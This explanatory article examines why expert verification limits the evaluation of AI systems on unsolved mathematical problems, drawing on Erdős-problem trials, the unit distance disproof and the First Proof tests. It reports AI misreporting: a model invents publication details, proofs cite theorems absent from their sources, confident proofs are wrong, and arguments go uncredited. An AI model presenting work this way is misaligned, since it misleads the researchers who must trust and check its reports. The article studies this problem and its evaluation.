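# Expert verification as the bottleneck in evaluating AI on unsolved scientific problems

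## What must be checked when an AI answers an unsolved question?

Expert verification is how specialists establish whether a proposed answer to a scientific question is right. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) need it most for open problems, which have no known answer in the expert literature. AI systems now propose many answers to such problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the year's main cases. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers.

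Most of the evidence on how people check AI answers to unsolved questions comes from mathematics, because a complete proof settles its question permanently. In biology or chemistry, checking an answer requires experiments, and the conclusion remains provisional.

### With an answer key and without one

Most tests of AI systems use questions whose answers are already known, and grading means comparing each response with these reference answers. The experts do their work before the test begins. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a test in physics, chemistry and biology, a second expert reviewed every question, answer and explanation, and the writer and reviewer dropped any question they could not agree on. The open-ended research questions went through at least two such reviews. Once an answer key or marking scheme exists, it can be used to grade any number of models with little further expert work.

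Nobody has an answer key for an open problem, so an AI system's answer is only a candidate until someone confirms it, and confirming it is itself research. Experts must therefore do this work after the answer arrives, and do it again for the next one. Tests that ask for full proofs create a similar burden. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that graders must repeat a considerable effort for every new system in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research.

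### Five checks

Whoever receives a candidate answer has several things to find out, and an answer can pass on one count and fail on the next.

1. Is it correct? Within days of OpenAI's release of the 722 manuscripts, three had dropped out over a sign error and fourteen had needed revision, as Liu records.
2. Does it answer the question the asker had in mind? Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 of Erdős's problems; of 63 technically correct solutions, 50 solved a reading that missed Erdős's intent.
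3. Is it new? The same system solved Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a variant of an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad.
4. Does it credit its sources? After OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work, according to Liu.
5. Does anyone understand it well enough to use it? Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of his Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* relates.

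Verification in the strict sense means checking that an answer is correct and that it addresses the intended question. Novelty, credit and understanding are separate matters. Importance is also separate, because a result can be correct and new without interesting anyone.

The Google DeepMind trial shows how many candidate answers each check can remove. The system's own filter passed 212 of the 700 responses as possibly correct, and human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but did not answer the intended question, often because the system had interpreted a technical term differently from the problem list. Of the remaining 13, eight matched solutions already in the literature and five seemed new. The team had counted nine as new before it searched the literature more thoroughly. Feng and colleagues describe that search,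 along with working out what each problem really meant, as the longest and most arduous part of the work. For problem 75, the system correctly solved a nontrivial problem exactly as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then noticed that his wording was faulty.

Understanding is harder to establish, since people can use a fact without grasping why it holds. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a case of the Hodge conjecture which OpenAI proved in October made his own work easier, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet; Argumenty i Fakty's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ* relays his remarks from the Financial Times. He could use the theorem, but the ideas in the proof, which might solve other problems, are unavailable until someone works through them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects OpenAI's October results to have practical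 value provided that human mathematicians come to understand what is clever in them.

### Proofs, proof assistants, AI graders and referees

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed list of logical axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last statement is the theorem. Checking a proof in this form takes no insight, because the checker only has to find each statement among the axioms or find the two earlier statements that yield it.

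Mathematicians rarely write out every step of a proof. They leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and much of the work of checking a journal proof is deciding whether the missing steps hold. A proof assistant is software that checks an argument someone has written out in full in a formal language, using a small program called the kernel to test every step. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalization. Lean is the proof assistant used most for the results above.

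An AI grader is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that reads a candidate answer and judges whether it is correct. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, a cheap model receives the problem, the candidate proof and a known correct proof. It judges the candidate four times, and the candidate passes if at least three verdicts favour it. On open problems, the grader has no correct proof for comparison. In *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), four models judged each submission by working out what the problem demanded and inspecting the decisive steps. Unlike a kernel, an AI grader offers no guarantee and can pass a wrong answer, an error called a false positive.

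A referee is a researcher in the question's narrow field who grades a candidate answer as a journal reviewer would. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which the organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, to grade AI systems' solutions, and brought them together at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Each system's solutions carried an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that the referees did not know which company's system they were grading. Correctness counted most, but the referees also judged whether a solution contained new ideas, was well written and cited earlier work. The organisers told them that a correct and comprehensible solution should never rank below "minor revisions", however bad the writing.

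A computer can in principle determine whether a proof is correct, provided that someone has written it out in full. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that this was done for the Riemann proof. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it after running the checker. A computer can also confirm that the proven theorem matches, symbol for symbol, a formal statement fixed in advance. But a person who knows the field has to judge whether the formalization is faithful, meaning that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question.

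A machine search can show that a result is not new by finding an earlier solution, but finding nothing does not show that the result is new. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the public list had not marked as solved. Credit depends on where an idea came from, which may be a private conversation or a paper in the training data, and a formal proof does not record that. All ten of OpenAI's August results had Lean certificates, but these had no bearing on the dispute over whose ideas they were. Formal verification also does not show that anyone understands a result, since a proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has read.

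### The generator-verifier gap

Some problems have answers that are far easier to check than to find, a difference called the generator-verifier gap. Factoring is an example. To write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, someone could try dividing it by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how it was found. With numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but trial division would not finish in any practical amount of time.

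Some unsolved questions ask whether a general statement is true, such as Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A single case is easy to confirm (100 = 3 + 97), but confirming a billion cases still leaves infinitely many unchecked. Proving the conjecture therefore requires an argument that covers every case, and whoever checks the proof must follow that argument.

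Whether the gap exists can depend on whether the answer proves or disproves the conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map can always be reversed if it passes a certain test on its derivatives. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude, an explicit formula in three variables, and others verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture on distances also gave a counterexample, but that conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single drawing could refute it. The model built the counterexample using algebraic number theory, and a group of nine mathematicians verified and explained it.

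*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, so that a program can grade answers without human review. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the vast majority of open problems cannot be checked this easily, because they call for a proof of a general statement.

A weaker claim is that checking a proof is still easier than inventing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models mark the steps of their own proofs, and the models agreed with human annotators on a larger share of the steps than they had gotten right. A grader that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators exactly as often as the steps were right, so the result shows only that the models did better than blind approval. It does not show how often they catch the one false step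 that makes a long proof fail.

### Why evaluation moved to open problems

Testers took up open problems in 2025 and 2026, despite the difficulty of grading them, partly because tests with known answers no longer told models apart. The clearest example is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test. The tier had 50 problems at launch and 43 after a revision in June 2026, which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Fixing errors raises the score that a perfect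 system could reach, but it can hardly explain most of such a large rise. The errors also show that experts make many mistakes even when they write an answer key in advance and have plenty of time.

Using problems that are still open also protects against leakage, because they should have no public solution for a model to have seen in training or to look up. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 40 problems that were solved only in 2026. Without outside sources, the systems each solved between zero and seven. With web access, they solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. The protection fails if a problem labelled open has already been solved, and "open" on the Erdős list means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a solution and found none.

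*OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures about number sequences, also aims primarily to learn whether AI can advance the frontier of a field. AI still has much room to improve by that measure. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four models solved none. However, a model that found an argument but failed to write it in Lean would have scored nothing for it.

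### The bottleneck claim in two versions

The mathematician Terence Tao has said that AI reduces the cost of generating ideas to almost zero and makes verification the bottleneck, as reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Many papers now open with some form of this claim. It can mean two things, each of which needs different evidence.

The cost version holds that expert time is the most expensive part of evaluating an AI system on open problems, costing more than the computing. *TCS-BENCH* takes this position when it calls manual verification "prohibitively slow and expensive". Comparing the two costs would test the claim, with unpaid hours valued at what the experts could otherwise earn. If the computing costs more than the experts' time, the cost version is false for that case.

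According to the scarcity version, expert time is the input nobody can increase quickly, whatever they pay. Feng and colleagues write that relatively few experts can judge a given solution, and that even they need substantial time. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, treat human attention as strictly limited and expect mass-produced manuscripts to outpace it. If an organiser could find enough qualified referees within weeks, by paying or by asking widely, the scarcity version would be false for that field. One version can be true without the other, since a referee who works for nothing costs the organiser little but may still be one of five people able to do the job.

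How much expert time a stream of candidates consumes depends on how many of them are wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the arithmetic. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, r the share of wrong ones that an automatic filter rejects, and m the share of right ones that it rejects by mistake. The number of human reviews for each right answer kept is then

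1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m)).

If one candidate answer in 100 is right, experts without a filter read 100 candidates for each correct one. A filter that rejects 90% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones reduces that to about 11. Fewer errors by AI systems or better filters can therefore make expert time less of a limit without adding experts.

The bottleneck may also move from verification to another task. In his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided the work after problem-solving into generating proofs, verifying them, explaining them, publishing them and absorbing them into what the next generation learns. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he judged AI strong at generation and improving quickly at verification, but thought the later stages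 still needed people. Briggs, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, expects something similar in the quantitative social sciences, where adjudication and attention become scarce as research becomes easier to produce. On this view, a perfect proof checker would end the shortage of people who can judge whether an answer is right, but too few people would have time to learn from it.

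## Why does the checking need specialists?

Checking an argument is usually easier than finding it, but checking a research result still draws on knowledge that outsiders lack and cannot easily look up. Specialists have a sense of which steps in an argument tend to fail. They know what their field has already published, sometimes under another name, and what a term means when a problem leaves out the definition. For some questions, very few people have all of this knowledge, which makes referees hard to recruit.

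Two OpenAI announcements about Erdős's problems show what specialists add. Outside experts examined the October 2025 claim only after the company published it, but they examined the May 2026 claim before publication.

### The ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed all ten as "open". Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had only located solutions that were already published, as Feng and colleagues note.

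The mistake concerned novelty, so checking the proofs line by line would not have revealed it. Bloom could correct it at once because he knew how he had compiled his list.

Some earlier solutions are hard to find because their authors did not know they had solved the problem. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and Feng and colleagues think its authors were unaware of this. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample that settles problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. Searching for either problem by name would not turn up these results. Someone has to remember the remark, or recognise that an old theorem covers the new case.

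Conventions cause a different kind of error. Mathematicians use the word "convolution" for several ways of combining two sequences f and g. Additive convolution sums the products f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, and Dirichlet convolution sums them over all pairs with ab = n. For n = 6, the first uses pairs such as 1 and 5, while the second uses pairs such as 2 and 3. A solver who picks the wrong meaning can write a correct proof that doesn't answer the question. Feng and colleagues list this confusion as one cause of their system's correct but irrelevant answers. Bloom's site states its conventions, but the team had not passed them on to the system, so some of these errors were avoidable. A specialist can often tell which meaning the author intended even when it isn't stated.

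### The unit distance proof

The second announcement concerned the conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, and nine of them published a companion paper alongside it.

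Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to a number field of degree 2, where the degree measures the size of the field. The model used a sequence of fields whose degree, written 2f, grows without limit. Each field has to contain many numbers of absolute value 1, because adding such a number to a point moves it exactly one unit. In the simplified proof that Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give, the field contains at least this many of them:

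(k + 1)^f / h.

Here k is a whole number that stays the same for every field in the sequence, and h is the class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in the field. If h grew faster than (k + 1)^f, the formula would guarantee nothing. The proof therefore uses fields from an infinite class field tower, which keeps h below r^(2f) for some fixed r. Each field then contains at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f of the required numbers, and a large enough k makes this bound grow as fast as the proof needs.

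A number theorist can see quickly that the argument depends on the existence of such towers, which Golod and Shafarevich established in the 1960s. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because they expected him to know this construction. He writes that he soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers won the Fields Medal, but he writes in the same paper that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

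Specialists also know from experience where to be suspicious. Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, partly because one must balance the size of the primes against several other quantities. Will Sawin explains that, for any one fixed field, the natural calculation gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so it gives no reason to try changing the field. A reader who knows these difficulties would check the growth rates first, while an outsider might spend that time on routine algebra.

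The specialists also improved the proof. The model had used many primes, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. Alon and colleagues give an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ for one simple choice of primes, and Sawin separately raised the exponent to 1.014. The specialists traced the main ideas to earlier work, including papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on class field towers. Melanie Matchett Wood complains in the companion paper that the AI-written version did not properly cite closely related ideas.

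The nine also had to judge how much the result mattered. Bloom thinks it shows that number theory has more to contribute to such geometric questions than people suspected. But he adds that the result brings no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts thought a proof would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample.

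The checking could be shared among specialists with different knowledge. Litt writes that the problem's mathematical context is far from his expertise, and he leaves others to judge its importance. Wood and Arul Shankar, who both know the number theory, had not come across the problem before OpenAI's solution. Noga Alon knew its history well and had heard Erdős lecture on it many times.

Finding the counterexample was harder to divide in this way. According to Bloom, a mathematician would have had to be willing to spend serious time on the problem and to doubt Erdős's belief, trust the plan of generalising his grid, and know enough class field theory to see that it could work. Wood believes that the same group of experts, given similar time, would have found a counterexample themselves. But nobody had a reason to bring them together until the AI proof appeared.

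Dividing the work still requires an organiser who knows whom to ask. OpenAI had a famous problem and the means to interest leading mathematicians in it. Most people with a candidate answer to check have neither, and some fields have few experts to approach. Litt says that his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few practitioners that arguably every problem in it gets too little attention. Scientific American similarly reports that only a small group of people worldwide could write questions for FrontierMath's hardest tier.

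The length of a proof affects how many people can check it. Victor Wang says the verification went smoothly because the simplified argument fits into a few pages and assumes only a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. He suspects participants would have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer proof. Once a few specialists have found a short version, many more people can confirm it.

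The May announcement is poor evidence of how often such claims are correct, because OpenAI invited the mathematicians to examine a proof that it already had reason to take seriously. Wood points out that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### Skilled outsiders with web access

The best-known comparison of experts with skilled outsiders is *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), which assembled 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject wrote the questions. Other experts in that subject then answered them, as did skilled non-experts, who had similar training in a different subject. The non-experts spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average and could use the web freely, but not AI assistants.

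The experts chose the right answer 65% of the time, and the non-experts 34%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the non-experts, who had advanced scientific training, did only nine percentage points better than guessing after half an hour of searching. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts answered correctly and non-experts did not, so ordinary questions in these subjects might show a smaller gap.

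The experts' own score rose to 74% after Rein and colleagues set aside clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect, but about a quarter of their answers still disagreed with the key. Some of the answers in the key may have been wrong. Specialisation may also explain some of the disagreement, since someone with a doctorate in organic synthesis may be an outsider on a question about quantum chemistry.

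Choosing among GPQA's four answers resembles checking in that the right answer is already on the page, but it is harder because the options come without reasoning. Non-experts might have done better with a worked solution to read, so GPQA provides only indirect evidence about checking.

AI models have since overtaken both groups. The strongest model that Rein and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most non-experts got wrong and whose answers the experts agreed on. An outsider with a current model would do far better than the non-experts of 2023. But GPQA's questions all have settled answers, so these scores measure established knowledge and do not show whether an outsider with a model could judge a new result.

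### Errors in experts' own answer keys

Like FrontierMath, *Humanity's Last Exam* turned out to contain many errors in its expert-written answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered its roughly 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), an AI agent called Crow searched the published literature for evidence on 321 text-only questions, and independent experts also took part in the assessment.

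Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one read the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading.

Reviewers had little chance to catch such errors, because Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. The selection process probably made the problem worse, since the team kept only questions that leading AI models had failed to answer. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question stays in.

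Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. Removing the questions where a model's answer matches the key leaves 190 sound questions and, if no model happens to repeat a wrong key, all 50 faulty ones. This filtering alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, in which experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions across the whole test and on about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The figure was 25% with a single reviewer. The team treats this as a reason to consult several experts before declaring an answer wrong, which is fair because the reviewer may be the one who is mistaken. But even at 18%, experts disputed more than one answer in six.

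FrontierMath's errors were found in a similar way. Expert mathematicians had written the problems for Epoch AI, and other experts had vetted them. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but said it would finish a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

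The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, staff corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. The hardest tier was no worse than the rest, with changes to 19 of its 50 problems (38%) compared with 128 of the other 300 (43%).

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer solving each problem independently would need about as long. Reading the author's solution is much quicker, but it makes repeating the author's mistake easier. An AI system can attempt every problem from scratch using little expert time, and people can then concentrate on the cases where its answer differs from the answer key.

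In both audits, AI helped find errors that the original experts had missed, and human experts helped decide which objections were right. This weakens the idea that a specialist's approval guarantees correctness. It also shows that specialists can do more when they have help finding where to look.

### When good writing stops being evidence

Experts have never closely read everything they receive. They use a first look to decide which arguments deserve hours of work, and the quality of the writing used to help. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer who emphasised the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal".

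An author who does not understand a proof may spend a page on routine algebra and pass over the difficult step in one line. A specialist would notice this misplaced emphasis within minutes and could often stop reading. Emphasis is a less reliable sign of understanding in AI-written proofs, because a language model can reproduce the structure and tone of the many competent papers it learned from, whether or not its argument is sound. Tao warns that AI-written arguments will always look convincing, right or wrong. Wood expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

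Feng and colleagues found that their AI system's solutions tended to be far wordier than a journal paper. Because this was true of its output in general, wordiness gave a reader little help in telling good solutions from bad.

Bad writing often let experts reject weak work early, but good writing never guaranteed that a proof was right. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the audience applauded and newspapers reported a triumph. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. Even strong work from a trusted author always needed this kind of close reading. Nobody appears to have measured how much time experts saved by rejecting badly written work, so the extra time they need without that signal is uncertain. It will be greatest in fields that receive many wrong candidate answers, because specialists there must now read far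 into a polished argument before they can reject it.

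## How much expert time has checking taken?

Two projects have documented their checking in enough detail to show where the experts' time went. Google DeepMind reported how many answers people had to read in its run on Erdős's problems and which checks took them longest. First Proof's referees met for a fixed number of days, so the hours they spent can be roughly estimated.

### 700 Erdős problems

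From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia is based on the company's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier that assesses whether draft solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose could be right. Feng and colleagues relied on the verifier because their own experts could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems.

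| What remained | Number | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Responses the AI verifier kept | 212 | 488 problems yielded nothing that the verifier thought might be correct |
| Responses with a definite human verdict | 200 | 12 were ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 had fundamental flaws |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 | 50 answered something Erdős had not meant to ask |
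| Apparently new | 5 | 8 had solutions in the literature |

People graded the 212 responses in two stages. Most of the mathematicians in the first stage were not experts in the area of the problem they were reading. They quickly narrowed the responses to 27 candidates, and Feng and colleagues accept that the judgments at this stage may have been less reliable as a result. A smaller group of domain experts on the team then checked these candidates carefully. When they were satisfied that a solution was right but could not tell whether it was new, they consulted experts outside the company.

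The final tally has 63 technically correct responses, so at least 36 of them must have been filtered out before the domain experts' stage. Presumably the initial graders could already see that these solved a trivial version of the problem. The published counts don't show whether a hurried non-expert threw out a good answer by mistake, or how many good answers the verifier missed among the other 488 problems.

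Most of the 50 correct but irrelevant answers came from misread conventions, such as the confusion over convolution. In other cases the problem statement was faulty because the site or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy. For example, if someone asks for a set of numbers with a certain property and forgets to write "infinite", a set with one member may settle the question. Mathematicians learn nothing they wanted to know from such an answer, but it exposes the faulty wording, and the team planned to propose corrected statements. Working out what had gone wrong sometimes took considerable effort.

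The final step, which included the literature search, took the longest. Checkers can find an error by reading the proof, but an earlier solution could be in any paper from the past century. Easy results are harder to look up than important ones because people who find them may not think them worth publishing. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found even the solutions that still look new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, without publishing them.

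Establishing who deserved credit for the solutions took further work. Of the eight answers with earlier solutions, Aletheia had found five in the literature and reported them. In one of these reports, it invented publication details for a paper that is still unpublished. For the other three, Aletheia wrote its own proof and people later found an older one. The team scanned the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied the published proof. This check could not rule out that the model had absorbed the argument in training, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

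The literature search and then private consultation with outside experts reduced the count of new solutions from nine to five. None of the four others were dropped because of a mathematical error. Of the remaining five, three settle only one part of a problem with several parts, and a fourth, for problem 652, follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would make a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. They single out problem 1051 as of mild wider interest, and mathematicians working with AI later generalised its solution into a paper.

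People read between three and four responses for each one that was technically correct, about 16 for each one that answered the intended question, and about 42 for each apparently new result. Feng and colleagues published the full sequence of counts on Terence Tao's advice. They object that claims about AI accelerating science tend to report successes but leave out the time people spent checking failures or searching for possible plagiarism.

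### Problem 75

Problem 75 went through nearly every kind of check. It concerns graphs, which are collections of points with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two linked points different colours. The problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the counting numbers, whose finite pieces nevertheless each contain a large set of points with no links among them. For any ε above zero, this set must have more than n^(1 − ε) points whenever the piece has n points and n is large enough.

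Aletheia correctly proved that such a graph exists, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another Google DeepMind model attempted a harder version that Erdős had also posed, in which the unlinked points must make up at least a fixed fraction of every finite piece. Its proof gave a fraction of one quarter but contained an invalid step. The mathematicians repaired the step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that cannot be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics.

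The team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which the model had not cited. They had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or reproduced it.

After consulting outside experts, the team learned that Erdős had intended the graph itself to have only ℵ₁ points, a condition missing from the problem on Bloom's site. The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left the condition out, but he included it in two other papers. The graph in the second model's proof has more than ℵ₁ points, so the proof does not settle the harder version as Erdős meant it. By the time the team learned this, the mathematicians had already repaired the proof, traced its argument to 1982 and gone through the logs. If someone who knew all three papers had read the problem first, much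 of that work would have been unnecessary.

### First Proof without referees

The mathematicians who set First Proof's problems already have proofs, so the problems are not strictly open. But those proofs are unpublished, and an AI system may find a different argument, so someone still has to read what the system wrote.

In February 2026, the organisers published the first batch of ten problems, gave anyone a week to try them and then released their own solutions. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, the project had no funding and no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the submissions. The organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. They also struggled to tell how much of the work the AI had done without human guidance.

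The results of OpenAI's entry remained unsettled. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company, citing expert feedback, said at least five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed six, and mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of those. The company acknowledged that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. Choosing among attempts also takes expert time, which a count of solved problems doesn't include.

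In the organisers' own trial of public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems. The Sociable reports that only two held up when experts reviewed them.

### The second batch

For the second batch, the organisers founded a non-profit, ran every system themselves and arranged formal grading. Nature described the batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. According to *First Proof Second Batch*, each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The AI systems had 24 hours for the whole set and could write up to 12 pages per problem.

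The authors of the problems suggested suitable referees, and the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to confirm three for each problem. Two or three of them read each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The referees then chose among four grades:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining objections concern style.
- Minor revisions: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct, or faults in its citations or writing.
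- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- Reject: nobody can see a clear way to rescue the approach.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge making the correction, and to call the revision minor if they were confident enough not to need to see the result. The grade therefore also shows whether the solution would need more expert checking later.

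The editors turned the referees' reports into one verdict per solution. The table counts those verdicts alongside what each system's computing cost.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
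| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions earned one of the top two grades, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because repeated server errors at OpenAI prevented it from answering problem 6. The editors thought it would plausibly have earned the top grade there, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so alone. Timeouts corrupted part of Momus's run, so its nine rejections may understate what it could do.

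ProofCouncil, Moonshot and Momus are harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check the work along the way. ProofCouncil and Moonshot mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI also entered without a harness. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than the model alone and cost 27 times as much. Moonshot passed the same number and cost 41 times as much.

### What made the solutions hard to check

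The referees repeatedly complained that solutions explained the routine parts of an argument in great detail but rushed through the difficult ones. All the referees rejected ChatGPT's answer to problem 8, which was mostly clear but at the crucial step gave one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments, and several citations to important works that were irrelevant to the claim.

Citations that do not support the claim take especially long to check, because the referee has to know the cited paper or read it. On problem 4, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, both ChatGPT and Moonshot relied on two key lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. Even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a version of a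 conjecture that remains open.

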